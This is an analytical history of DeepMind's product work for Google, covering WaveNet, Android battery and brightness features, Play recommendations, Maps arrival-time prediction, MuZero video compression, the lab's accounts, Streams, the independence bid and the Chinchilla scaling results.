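| Assistant voice | Hours of recordings | Best older system | WaveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| US English I | 65 | 4.186 | 4.347 |
| US English II | 21 | 4.089 | 4.314 |
| US English, third party | 9 | 3.418 | 3.966 |
| Japanese | 28 | 4.072 | 4.236 |

Human speech scored 4.667, so WaveNet closed about a third of the remaining gap for the first English voice, less than the 51% in the original paper. The largest improvement was in the voice with the fewest recordings. A single WaveNet can learn from several speakers at once, and what it learns from one can help with another. In a more striking example from *Parallel WaveNet*, a male English voice with only ten hours of recordings scored 4.47 with WaveNet and 3.65 with the concatenative system. This may have mattered more to Google than a small gain in its best voice, because good new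 voices would need much less studio time.

Google started selling the technology on 27 March 2018, when it released a test version of Cloud Text-to-Speech, a service that lets other companies add speech to their software. It offered 32 voices, some made with WaveNet, and early customers included Cisco. Aharon (2018), in *Introducing Cloud Text-to-Speech powered by DeepMind WaveNet technology*, reported that the new US English WaveNet voices averaged 4.1 and cut the gap with human speech by over 70%. That figure is measured against Google's standard cloud voices, so it isn't directly comparable with the one-third improvement in the Assistant. Aharon put WaveNet more than 20% ahead of the standard cloud voices, so they must have scored about 3.4 or less, while the best older voice in the Assistant had scored almost 4.2.

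### How much of the work was Google's

Google's speech researchers were involved in WaveNet from the start, although DeepMind did most of the original research. "WaveNet: A Generative Model for Raw Audio" (2016) had nine authors, eight at DeepMind and one, Heiga Zen, at Google in London. Google also supplied the recordings, and the paper compared WaveNet with the kinds of system that Google was already using.

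DeepMind and Google shared the work of getting WaveNet into the Assistant much more evenly. In *High-fidelity speech synthesis with WaveNet* (2017), van den Oord, Li and Babuschkin wrote that this took "an equally significant engineering effort" by DeepMind's applied division and Google's speech team, comparing it with the invention of the new training method. The system had to generate sound quickly, start speaking promptly and be reliable. The acknowledgements in *Parallel WaveNet* thank both groups for "foundational contributions", and Zen is again among the authors. DeepMind has not published staff numbers or hours for either side, so their shares cannot be measured more exactly.

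WaveNet is probably the best early example of research and product work helping each other. DeepMind published the general method first, when it was far too slow to sell. The researchers then had to make it faster for a live product, a problem they could otherwise have ignored because slow generation doesn't greatly hinder research on sound quality. They solved it with a new training method, which they published seven weeks after the launch and believed would be useful in many other fields. The cooling project produced no comparable result for years.

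It is harder to say whether any of this brought AGI closer. Predicting each element of a sequence from the earlier ones is a general technique that researchers were already using for text, images and video, but the three corrections in Parallel WaveNet mostly served to make speech sound right. Some of DeepMind's senior researchers also spent part of a year on the project. They might otherwise have worked on something more general, though they did get a paper out of it, which makes the loss look smaller.

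### WaveRNN and later voices

Phones were a further problem because their processors are far weaker than data-centre chips. In February 2018 Kalchbrenner, eight other DeepMind researchers and Erich Elsen of Google Brain described a smaller network called WaveRNN. It went back to producing samples one after another instead of in parallel, but each step needed only five main calculations in sequence, compared with WaveNet's sixty. On a P100 it generated audio at four times real-time speed, and listeners detected no significant difference from WaveNet.

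To fit WaveRNN onto a phone, the team removed about 95% of the connections in the network. In benchmarks, a Snapdragon 835 phone processor then generated 29,100 to 31,400 audio samples per second, above the 24,000 needed. The older Snapdragon 808 reached at most 21,600, slightly too slow at that audio quality. In 800 comparisons with the full WaveRNN, listeners rated the phone version worse 273 times and better 71 times.

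WaveNet and WaveRNN later supplied speech for Maps navigation and Voice Search as well as the Assistant, according to Google DeepMind's retrospective. An extension called WaveNetEQ improved call quality in Duo, Google's video-calling app. WaveRNN also helped recreate the voice of Tim Shaw, a former American football player who had lost much of his speech to ALS, a progressive nerve disease.

Newer systems have since overtaken both. Google Cloud's *Cloud TTS release notes* list Neural2 voices from June 2022, the first of the voices now called Chirp from December 2023, and speech models based on Gemini from September 2025. The newest are Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and a lighter version, which Rechis and Cowen (2026) announced in *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* that the Flash model can copy a voice,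 with permission, from a 30-second sample and perform a scene for two speakers. Google was still selling WaveNet voices in 2026, with the first million characters free each month, according to Google Cloud's *Text-to-Speech AI*. Google DeepMind's role has also grown, and its *Gemini Audio* page now presents Google's main speech models as part of the lab's own range.

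## Features for Android, Play, Maps and YouTube, 2018–2022

From 2018, DeepMind also worked on features for Android, the Play app store, Maps and YouTube, which were already very widely used. Its DeepMind for Google group did much of this work with Google's product teams. The results are less well known than WaveNet or the cooling project, but two of them are described in detailed technical papers.

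### Battery and brightness in Android 9

Apps use power by updating in the background, and Android's engineers had been restricting this for years. As Ankapura (2018) explains in *Moar Power in Android 9 Pie and the future*, version 6 suspended background work for apps left unused for a long time, and version 8 limited background services more generally. However, waiting for an app to go unused still wastes some power.

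Adaptive Battery uses a convolutional neural network, the same broad type as WaveNet, to predict which apps the owner will open in the next few hours. Android then sorts the apps into five groups, which Android Developers' *Power management* lists as active, working set, frequent, rare and never. Active apps run without restrictions. A hotel app that the owner opens only when travelling belongs in the rare group, so Android strictly limits how often it can run background jobs or receive urgent messages. These limits don't apply while the phone is charging. If a phone lacks the prediction model, Android sorts apps by how recently the owner used them.

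Ben Poiesz, the Android product manager in charge, told VentureBeat that early discussions began shortly before August 2017. His team had considered hand-written rules, then asked specialists whether machine learning suited the problem. The Android and DeepMind teams worked on different floors of the same London building. DeepMind's model had to beat a hand-written rule by enough to make up for the power it consumed.

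The Android features were the lab's first product work for Google to run on a single mobile device, as DeepMind (2018) noted when it announced them. The need to limit the model's own power use was new. A neural network uses very little power compared with the chillers in a data centre, and WaveNet's voices came from Google's own servers. On a phone, every prediction uses some of the battery power it is meant to save. The researchers tried several approaches before choosing a convolutional network as the best compromise between accuracy and power use.

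Google first reported that apps woke the processor 30% less often, based on tests with its own staff. In the larger public trial, total processor use, including the model's own, fell by a little over 5%, and background data transmission fell by 10%.

A 5% cut in processor use does not mean 5% more battery life, because the screen and the radio use power too. It is unclear how much of the saving came from the neural network. Phones running the previous version of Android had none of these restrictions, so even crude sorting of apps would have saved something. Google did not publish the results for the hand-written rule. Poiesz said the main goal was to prevent the occasional day when one badly behaved app drains the battery, which an average would barely show.

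Before Adaptive Brightness, Android adjusted the screen to the surrounding light using a curve that the owner could shift with a slider. Shifting it to make the screen comfortable in a dark bedroom could leave the screen too dim in sunlight. Adaptive Brightness uses a model that learns only from the light sensor's reading and the brightness the owner chooses. The model does its heavier calculations when the owner moves the slider, and can otherwise look up a suitable brightness with little computation. Poiesz said it took about a week to settle.

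Owners in the trial moved the brightness slider 10% less often, and their phones used about as much power as before. The team also found that the old default brightness was too dim and raised it, so some of the improvement may not have come from learning personal preferences. Both features reached Google's Pixel phones on 6 August 2018 (Samat, 2018, *Android 9 Pie*).

### Recommendations in Google Play

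DeepMind was already helping with recommendations in Google Play when it announced the Android features. *App Discovery with Google Play, Part 2* (Balashankar, Koc and Guimaraes, 2016) describes a deep-learning system that Google's own staff had built to recommend apps before DeepMind became involved.

The later system had three stages, according to DeepMind's *Advanced machine learning helps Play Store users discover personalised apps* (2019):

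1. A candidate generator searches more than a million apps for those a user is likely to install, judging by earlier installations.
2. A reranker predicts the user's preferences among these candidates.
3. A third model weighs those predictions against several goals and picks the apps to display.

The researchers tried three kinds of neural network to learn users' preferences. The first was an LSTM, which reads a sequence one item at a time. It was more accurate than the existing system but slow with long histories. They replaced it with a Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which can relate all the items in a sequence to one another. The Transformer improved the results further but took more computation to train. They finally chose a simpler attention model, which gives each item in the history a weight and adds up the weighted items, using little computation.

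The candidate generator was also biased towards apps the store already promoted. If Google displays one app ten times as often as another, more people will probably install it, and a model trained on installations will recommend it even more. DeepMind's correction compares the share of each app's displays that lead to an installation with the median share across the store.

Suppose Google displays app A 10,000 times and 200 people install it, a rate of 2%. It displays app B 1,000 times and 60 people install it, a rate of 6%. The raw counts favour A by more than three to one. If the median rate is 4%, and each installation's weight is the app's rate divided by the median, then:

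- A's installations count for 200 × (2 ÷ 4) = 100
- B's installations count for 60 × (6 ÷ 4) = 90

The two apps are now almost equal. DeepMind did not publish its exact formula, so the division here is only the simplest version of the idea. The correction is also incomplete, because an app can have a high rate if Google shows it only to people who were already likely to want it.

The researchers trained the reranker on pairs of apps that a user had seen at the same time. If the user installed one and ignored the other, the model learned to rank the installed app higher. This worked better than predicting the chance of installation for each app alone, because the store has to rank apps against each other.

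The third model maximises one main measure while requiring a percentage improvement in others. It solves this problem separately for each request, so the balance can change with a user's interests. DeepMind reported that the method could raise the secondary measures considerably with little effect on the main one, but did not say which measures Google chose. It called the overall improvements to Play "significant" but gave no number, making this the least well-documented of the four collaborations.

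### Arrival times in Google Maps

Google Maps measures current traffic speeds using location data from people using the app. Drivers also need to know how fast traffic will be moving on a road they will reach in half an hour, which Google already estimated by combining live speeds with past traffic patterns. *Traffic prediction with advanced Graph Neural Networks* (Lange and Perez, 2020) announced a better method that DeepMind had developed with the Maps team.

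The method starts by joining short pieces of road into longer stretches, called supersegments, that follow common routes. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She et al., 2021) describes a system in which an average supersegment has about 20 pieces, each 50 to 100 metres long, and so covers one or two kilometres. The system represents each supersegment as a graph, in which each point is a piece of road and a link joins two pieces that connect.

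The neural network takes in the length and type of each road, its traffic speeds over roughly the last half hour, and its usual speeds at that time of the week. It repeatedly updates its description of each piece of road using information from the neighbouring pieces, so a slowdown on one piece can affect the forecast for the next. It then predicts the travel time for the whole supersegment.

It makes separate forecasts for departures now and in 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes. Suppose a stretch should take 100 seconds for a car entering it now and 150 seconds for one entering in ten minutes. For a driver who will get there in four minutes, the system estimates a value between the two:

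100 + (4 ÷ 10) × (150 − 100) = 120 seconds

Google Maps adds the predicted travel time for each stretch of road to the driver's running total and uses the new total to choose the forecasts for the next stretch. Google calculates the forecasts in advance for about a million supersegments and stores them in a table, since running the network for every request would be too slow. It uses simpler models for quieter roads outside those supersegments.

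DeepMind's first prototype used a separate network for each supersegment, which would have meant training millions of networks. A graph network can handle stretches of any size, so one model could cover many roads. But training was unstable because some graphs had two points and others had more than a hundred, and models saved at different stages of training predicted noticeably different arrival times. The team partly solved this with MetaGradients, a reinforcement learning technique that adjusts how quickly a network changes as it trains.

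The largest gains Lange and Perez listed were 51% in Taichung, 43% in Sydney and 37% in Osaka. ActuIA, a French technology site, gave 16% for London and Copenhagen. These percentages are reductions in the number of trips whose prediction error exceeds a threshold that Google has not disclosed. Lange and Perez called them improvements in accuracy, which makes them sound larger than they were. Lau (2020), in *Google Maps 101*, reported that more than 97% of predictions were already accurate. If that figure uses the same threshold and holds for Sydney, a 43% reduction would cut inaccurate predictions from about 3 trips in 100 to 1.7.

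The graph of how roads connect may have contributed less than the announcement implied. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues tested several methods on a week of real trips in January 2021. The table gives each method's typical error in seconds, with extra weight on large errors. The middle method is a neural network that receives data on the pieces of road but not on how they connect.

| City | Live speeds only | Network without connections | Graph network |
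|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 130.1 | 119.8 | 118.6 |
| Los Angeles | 154.2 | 139.0 | 138.1 |
| Tokyo | 211.9 | 182.7 | 182.0 |
| Singapore | 127.5 | 109.4 | 108.8 |

The connections removed about one second of error, and at least 90% of the improvement over live speeds came without them. The comparison is imperfect because the two neural networks had backup models for roads with missing data and the simple method did not. The two networks could also differ more on the rare bad trips than in typical error, but Derrow-Pinion and colleagues counted those trips only for the graph network. Still, it looks as though a more ordinary neural network with the same data would have given Maps most of the benefit.

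Thirteen of the paper's 17 authors did the work at DeepMind, and the other four were at Google.

### MuZero and video compression on YouTube

In 2019 DeepMind created MuZero, a program to master games without knowing their rules. It learned chess, Go, shogi and Atari games by trial and error, building a model of what each move would lead to and using it to look ahead. By December 2020 its developers were considering practical uses. David Silver, one of the lead researchers, told Fortune (2020) that video compression was among the most promising, and that early experiments suggested a 5% saving in bandwidth.

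The idea came from DeepMind. Colin Murdoch, its chief business officer, said in *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (Kahn, 2022) that his team suspected they could turn compression into something like a game, with each frame of a video as a move.

YouTube compresses much of its video with VP9, a free format that saves space by storing how a frame differs from others. For each frame, the software sets a quantisation parameter from 0 to 255. A lower number preserves more detail but uses more data. The aim is to get the best picture within a data limit for the whole video, so using too much on a quiet opening leaves too little for the action later. The choices also affect one another, because a blurred frame is a poor reference for the frames that depend on it.

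Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, gave this one decision to MuZero and left the rest of VP9 alone. The difficulty was how to score it. A common approach deducts a penalty for going over budget, but no single penalty suited every video, and the researchers could not get good results that way. They made MuZero compete with its own past performance instead. The program kept a running average of its earlier attempts at each video with each budget, and scored a new attempt as follows:

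- If the new attempt and the average were both within budget, the new attempt won if its picture quality was higher.
- If either went over budget, the new attempt won if it overspent by less.

MuZero scored +1 when it beat its own past average on a video and −1 when it fell short. That average rose as MuZero improved. Videos that were hard to compress did not put it at a disadvantage, because each result was compared only with its earlier results on the same video.

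Mandhane and colleagues trained MuZero on 20,000 short videos and tested it on 3,062 five-second clips. Its best version needed 6.28% less data than VP9's standard method for the same quality as measured by PSNR, which compares the original and compressed pictures pixel by pixel. On VMAF, a measure designed to match what viewers notice, the saving was only 1.88%, which isn't surprising, since they had trained MuZero to improve PSNR. The best version exceeded the data limit in 16% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard method.

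DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on live YouTube traffic. No outside check of this figure is available, and DeepMind did not say which measure of quality it had held constant. DeepMind wrote that the system ran on "a portion" of live traffic, while Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, told Kahn on the same day that it ran on most videos. Both can be true if the portion was large. A 4% average saving across videos also may not mean a 4% cut in YouTube's total traffic, because people watch some videos far more than others.

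MuZero is best known for looking ahead by searching through possible moves, but here it searched only during training, when it ran 200 simulations before choosing each setting. Compression has to be fast, so in the tests the program skipped the search and used the setting its neural network rated highest. The network had learned from the results of the searches run in training.

The system also did badly on slideshows. It used data on the transitions between slides, where the picture was changing, and left too little for the slides that people wanted to see. YouTube's engineers fixed this with hand-written rules, as the cooling team had done with chillers.

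Since 2018, DeepMind had also worked with YouTube on a model that labels videos according to whether they meet the guidelines for carrying advertisements. The project was related to Google's main source of income, but DeepMind's *YouTube* (2023) gives no figures for the model's accuracy. AutoChapters, a project with the YouTube Search team, divided videos into titled sections. One model proposed the sections and their start times, and a second used text, images and sound to write the titles. Li (2022) reported in *DeepMind details AI work with YouTube on video compression and AutoChapters* that AutoChapters covered 8 million videos by July 2022.

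### General research and ordinary engineering

All these projects suited machine learning because Google already had the data and could easily check predictions against what happened: when a driver arrived, whether a shopper installed an app, or whether a phone's owner adjusted the brightness. The researchers had a number to improve and a working system to compare with, and they did not have to think deeply about what counted as a good outcome. This made the work much easier than building a machine that can cope with unfamiliar problems.

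The YouTube project has the best claim to be an application of general-intelligence research. DeepMind had designed MuZero to learn many different tasks with one method, and Julian Schrittwieser and Thomas Hubert, who had helped create it, co-wrote the compression paper. The work also produced a new way of training such programs to operate within a limit. DeepMind said it wanted a single algorithm that could optimise thousands of real systems. The method was general, but the program that YouTube used could only compress video.

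The Maps model also drew on general research. Its network used components exactly as they appear in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018), a paper about helping AI systems reason about objects and their relations. The paper's first author, Peter Battaglia, also worked on the Maps model. However, the test results suggest that the model depended less on this research than DeepMind's announcement implied.

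The Android and Play features were mostly ordinary applied machine learning. Their designers chose among familiar types of network, and much of the skill lay in making them efficient enough to run. The work was hard and useful, but a good product team could have done it without an AGI laboratory, and Google had such teams. The same is true of AutoChapters and probably of the advertising labels, though DeepMind has published little about how they worked.

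Murdoch's job included finding these matches between research and products, which he joked was like running a dating service, according to Intel's *How Google DeepMind Turns AI Research into Application*. The projects also had people in common. Timothy Mann worked on both Play and video compression, and the compression paper's acknowledgements include Chris Gamble, who had worked on cooling. DeepMind seems to have relied partly on a standing group of specialists, with researchers such as Schrittwieser joining when a project used their methods.

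None of these projects created a new business for Google. It sold WaveNet's voices to other companies, but the later projects improved existing services that it offered free and funded with advertising. It also licensed one of these services, Maps, to firms such as taxi apps. A saving of 4% on video data or 5% on processor use can be worth a great deal across a billion users, but Google has not published what any of these improvements earned or saved.

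## Who asked for the work, who paid, and DeepMind's bid for independence, 2015–2021

Google's demand for DeepMind's help seems to have been fairly weak before ChatGPT. Google's product teams asked for help and often got it. But DeepMind kept its funding while losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and it could let a commercial project lapse without visible penalty. Alphabet's executives were much firmer about keeping the lab than about getting its help. Hassabis and his co-founders tried for years to loosen Google's control, and one argument against doing so was that Google was DeepMind's only customer.

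### The applied division

Suleyman ran the applied division that Hassabis had set up after the sale. He was Head of Applied AI when he, Hassabis and Legg signed *DeepMind's work in 2016*, their review of that year. Putting one of the three founders in charge suggests the lab took this work seriously. Suleyman left for a job at Google at the end of 2019.

DeepMind has never published the size of its applied division. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021) put the whole lab at around 1,000 staff and described the applied division as separate from the main lab and its AGI research. In practice people moved between the two, as some WaveNet and MuZero researchers did, so even an exact headcount for the division would leave out researchers who joined a project for a few months and then went back to their own work.

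Some projects, such as cooling and the Android features, came from Google's staff, and others, such as WaveNet and video compression, came from DeepMind's. No one who has described these projects mentions an order from Google's senior management. That is only moderate evidence that there were no such orders, since a lab has little reason to publicize requests it resented or refused.

The public list of projects is also incomplete. DeepMind told reporters in 2017 that it had improved AdWords, Google's system for selling advertisements, but could not give details, according to BusinessTech's *Google’s new phone shows how a $400 million bet is starting to pay off* (2017). Because Google depended on advertising, the AdWords work may have been worth more to it than the better-known work on cooling or phone batteries.

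### Pressure from Alphabet's finance staff

Ruth Porat became Google's chief financial officer in 2015 and began cutting costs across the group. BusinessTech reported that she forced some of its more speculative projects to show how they would become profitable. DeepMind, which had reported no revenue in its first year under Google, reported £40 million in 2016, all from other Alphabet companies.

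The timing fits the idea that Porat pushed DeepMind to start earning, but it fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that DeepMind had nothing to charge for until its cooling system went into use that year. The £40 million was well short of the £104 million DeepMind spent on staff and related costs.

Money caused some friction. Before AlphaGo's match in Seoul in March 2016, Hassabis promised $1 million to the winner without Google's approval, according to a person familiar with the company's finances. Google's finance staff had to rush to send the money, which eventually went to non-profit organisations. The amount was trivial for Google, and the episode mostly shows that Google was used to paying for things Hassabis did without asking first.

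Alphabet's later behaviour suggests that it did not put strong financial pressure on DeepMind. The lab's annual loss grew from £94 million in 2016 to £477 million in 2019, when Alphabet also waived a £1.1 billion debt the lab owed. An owner determined to make the lab cover its costs would presumably have cut its budget sooner.

Hassabis was also free to put large teams on work with no obvious buyer. Three people with knowledge of the effort told reporters in 2025 that he had asked staff to find problems so big that solving one could win a Nobel Prize. Google replied that a Nobel had never been an end in itself. One result was AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind gave it away to scientists, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold has never earned Alphabet significant revenue, though it led to a sister company,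 Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to look for new drugs.

Google may still have benefited from this. A famous lab attracts researchers who might otherwise work for a competitor, and that could justify a good deal of unprofitable science. If Google mainly wanted recruitment and prestige from DeepMind, it had little reason to fill the lab's time with product work.

### What DeepMind's accounts show

In 2016, its first year with any revenue, DeepMind took in £40 million and lost £94 million. By 2018 both figures were much larger.

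| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Running costs (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | +44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | +102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | +61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | +113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | +174 |

The figures for 2018 and 2019 come from *DeepMind's mounting losses show why it's hard to run an AI research lab*, a news article on the filings, and the 2020 figures come from TechTalks. The rest come from DeepMind's filed accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2024.

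DeepMind's revenue for the five years to 2024 totaled £6.1 billion, or more than $7.8 billion, all of it from other Alphabet companies. Press coverage has reported this alongside the more than $9.6 billion of Google money that DeepMind has spent on operating expenses. The larger figure probably covers a longer period, because running costs in those five years came to about £5.5 billion, or roughly $7.1 billion. Subtracting $9.6 billion from $7.8 billion would therefore give a large loss, although DeepMind reported a profit in each of those years.

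The money largely goes round in a circle. In its accounts for 2024, DeepMind describes an arrangement that works like this:

1. Other Alphabet companies employ the lab's staff and charge DeepMind for them. In 2024 this came to £1,012 million.
2. DeepMind has about £102 million of other costs, which brings the total to £1,114 million.
3. It charges other Alphabet companies for research and development, and includes a profit margin in the fee. In 2024 it charged £1,325 million, 19% more than its costs.

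Since 2020, DeepMind's revenue and costs have risen and fallen together every year, as one would expect if it calculates its fees mainly by adding a margin to its costs.

DeepMind's first profit, in 2020, seems to have come from a change in this arrangement. Revenue more than tripled that year, while total costs rose by only 9%. Staff costs fell slightly, from £473 million in 2019 (ITPro, *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*) to £467 million in 2020 (TechTalks). The lab is unlikely to have done three times as much work for Alphabet with much the same wage bill. More likely, Alphabet went from paying about a third of the lab's costs to paying all of them, plus a margin. DeepMind gave no specific reason for the jump in revenue.

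A source told CNBC that the rise could be "creative accounting", and DeepMind did not comment. TechTalks took this to mean that Alphabet could set whatever price made DeepMind look profitable. That goes a little too far, because companies in the same group have to charge each other something, and tax authorities generally expect the price to be close to what unrelated companies would agree. Ernst & Young, DeepMind's auditor, wrote that it had reviewed the company's pricing policy and tested the calculations for 2024.

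Even a proper price of this kind is very little guide to the value of the work. Suppose a lab spends £100 million and adds 10%. It will charge £110 million whether all its researchers spend the year on protein folding or on improving Google Maps, even if the improvement to Maps then earns Google an extra £1 billion. Learning the market value of the work would require a buyer who could go elsewhere or a lab that could sell to someone else, and Google and DeepMind had neither freedom with each other.

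The revenue figures cannot show the share of staff on product work either. DeepMind withholds any breakdown of its revenue under an exemption in British company law for details that would seriously harm a business if published.

The accounts also omit some of what happens in the lab. DeepMind wrote in its 2023 accounts that the merger with Google Brain, the biggest change in its history, had "no impact on the operations of the company". Its non-staff costs fell from £564 million in 2023 to £102 million in 2024, and the directors' only explanation is lower charges from the rest of the group. The £102 million seems too small to include the computing power for Gemini, so Alphabet presumably records most of that cost elsewhere.

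DeepMind's balance sheet still includes a capital contribution of £1,115 million from its owner, which matches the debt Alphabet waived in 2019. Alphabet has since taken back £175 million through a dividend in 2023. At the end of 2024, DeepMind's past losses and that dividend still exceeded all its profits by £559 million.

### Streams, a product for hospitals

DeepMind's main product for customers outside Google was Streams, a phone app for doctors and nurses. It checked patients' blood tests for signs of sudden kidney damage, which can kill quickly if nobody notices, and sent an alert to the right specialist. It detected these signs using a standard formula from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), without machine learning. The app was useful because it got the result to a doctor quickly.

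DeepMind developed Streams with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals that gave it access to the records of about 1.6 million patients. In 2017 Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by supplying these records to test the app without properly informing the patients. No one has shown that Google asked for the project. Suleyman had a strong personal interest in health care, and working with hospitals gave DeepMind a chance to build something useful that was unrelated to search or advertising.

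In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division, saying this would help the app reach many more hospitals. The transfer took until September 2019 because each hospital had to agree to a new contract. Privacy campaigners protested loudly. DeepMind had promised never to connect patients' data to Google's products or accounts, and critics thought the move broke that promise. Google replied that the hospitals still controlled the data. In 2021 Google decided to close the app.

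The transfer was defensible, because a research lab is badly suited to selling software to hospitals and supporting it day and night, and most of that work had little to do with AGI. But the transfer also removed the main part of DeepMind that served outsiders. After 2019 the lab depended more on Google, and it had seen that Google could take over a successful applied team even when the team's work had never been for Google.

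### The trading project

DeepMind also considered using AI to trade on financial markets. In December 2015 a team from BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, met Hassabis and other executives in London to discuss a joint venture. Hassabis told them that DeepMind was "an Apollo programme" for solving intelligence, according to notes of the meeting that one person read to reporters. The same person said that talk of markets sounded "grubby" after that.

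DeepMind and BlackRock kept talking anyway and came up with a project called DeepTick, which DeepMind later decided to continue without BlackRock. Joe Fenton, a product manager with a background in physics and corporate finance, led a team of more than 20 researchers and engineers. They fed the system large amounts of noisy market data and tried to build an investment product from it.

A former employee said the system sometimes beat the market in simulations. Simulations can overstate how well a system would trade, because a program can do well on old prices by learning patterns that never recur, and real trades cost money and move the price. Former employees said the complexity of the markets proved difficult even for AI. They also said Hassabis was more interested in other things, and the project faded away without an announcement. Google declined to comment on it, saying only that its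 teams constantly reassess their priorities.

DeepMind's handling of the project suggests that it had considerable freedom. It chose the idea, found a possible partner, dropped the partner and then let the work end, apparently without any instruction from Google. If Alphabet had been pressing the lab hard for profits, someone would probably have objected when its leaders lost interest in a possible source of them. The former employees may not have heard about such an objection, because they were describing events inside DeepMind and may have known little about its dealings with Alphabet.

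A profitable trading business would also have strengthened DeepMind's position in its talks with Google by bringing in money from outside, which neither AlphaGo nor AlphaFold did.

### The attempt to leave Google

When Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within the group, as Google's self-driving car project soon did under the name Waymo. Three people familiar with the effort said that Porat and other executives refused because they considered AI too important to Google's strategy. The executives also pointed out that Waymo could expect to sell to a broad range of people and businesses, whereas DeepMind's only customer was Google.

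The executives were right about the customer. DeepMind sold nothing to the public, and its accounts for the following years show no income from outside Alphabet. An independent DeepMind would therefore have needed either investors willing to cover its losses or a contract under which Google paid for work it already received as the owner. This would have been a bad deal for Google, because the lab might also have started working for Google's competitors.

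But the executives' two arguments are somewhat hard to reconcile. In 2015 DeepMind did a modest amount of work for its one customer, Google, which had a second AI team that could do much of the same work. If DeepMind was too important to release, it must have been mostly because of what Google expected to need from it later. That would explain why Alphabet asked for so little in these years but refused to give up the right to ask for more.

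Several people familiar with the bid for independence said Hassabis believed AI would be developed responsibly only if DeepMind was separate from Google's need for profit. Escaping product work does not seem to have been the founders' main motive. An independent DeepMind could still have negotiated with Google over which projects it took on and what it charged, and refused the rest.

At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, DeepMind's leaders told employees that they planned to break away from Google. According to Axios's summary of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, he and Suleyman also persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a spin-off, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree.

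Hoffman's pledge of $1 billion, worth somewhat under £800 million at the time, would have kept DeepMind going for little more than a year, since its running costs reached £717 million in 2019. The debt that Alphabet waived that year was larger than the pledge. DeepMind would also have needed to buy computing power, which had been Hassabis's main reason for selling to Google. Any realistic version of independence probably required Google to keep supplying money or chips, and Google could have attached conditions to both.

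In April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks. The lab had just finished its first profitable year, but all its revenue came from Alphabet, so the profit did not answer the objection about customers.

There is no public sign that Google responded by demanding more product work, but the founders had failed to get an agreement that would have let them refuse such demands.

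## ChatGPT, the merger with Google Brain and the first Gemini, 2022–2023

In November 2022, less than two years after the independence talks ended, OpenAI, an AI lab in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT. Google's executives saw it as a threat to their search business, and Google began to need far more from DeepMind. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and gave the new unit the job of building models for its products. DeepMind had its own chatbot by then but had not released it.

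### Gopher and Chinchilla

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, much as WaveNet predicted sound. A token is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions.

In December 2021, DeepMind announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues tested it on 152 tasks in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), and it beat earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks for which comparable results existed. Greater size helped most with reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less with logic and mathematics. The researchers regarded this as general-intelligence research because they saw language models as "an ingredient towards intelligence".

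Developers at the time spent most of any extra computing power on making their models larger. Most of the biggest models trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether this was the best use of a fixed budget. The computation needed for training is roughly

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

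so a developer who doubles the size of a model without spending more must halve the text it trains on. The researchers described the model's prediction error, called its loss, with this formula:

loss = E + A ÷ Nᵃ + B ÷ Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can fully predict what people will write. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text. The best choice of N and D for a given amount of compute balances these two terms.

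DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find that balance. In one set of experiments, the team trained models of different sizes with the same computing budget. The smallest models did badly because they had too few parameters, and the largest because they were trained on too little text. The best size was in between, and repeating the experiment for nine budgets showed how it changed as the budget grew.

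Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the computing power, a developer should increase both the model's size and the amount of text about 3.2 times (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10). An influential 2020 study had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, a setting that controls how much each step of training changes the model. It should fall as training nears its end, but the earlier study had used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how long it was trained. This made short runs look worse than they should have, which hid some of the benefit of adding text as budgets grew.

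The team tested its conclusion by training a new model, Chinchilla, on the same computing budget as Gopher.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (billion) | Training tokens (billion) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 | 168 | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 of the subjects. This is good evidence for the rule, though the researchers had only two training runs at that scale to compare.

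The result also had commercial value. A model with a quarter of the parameters needs about a quarter of the computing power to produce each token, so a company running a popular chatbot saves money on every answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising error on a fixed training budget, and that developers now train small models on much more text to make them cheap to run.

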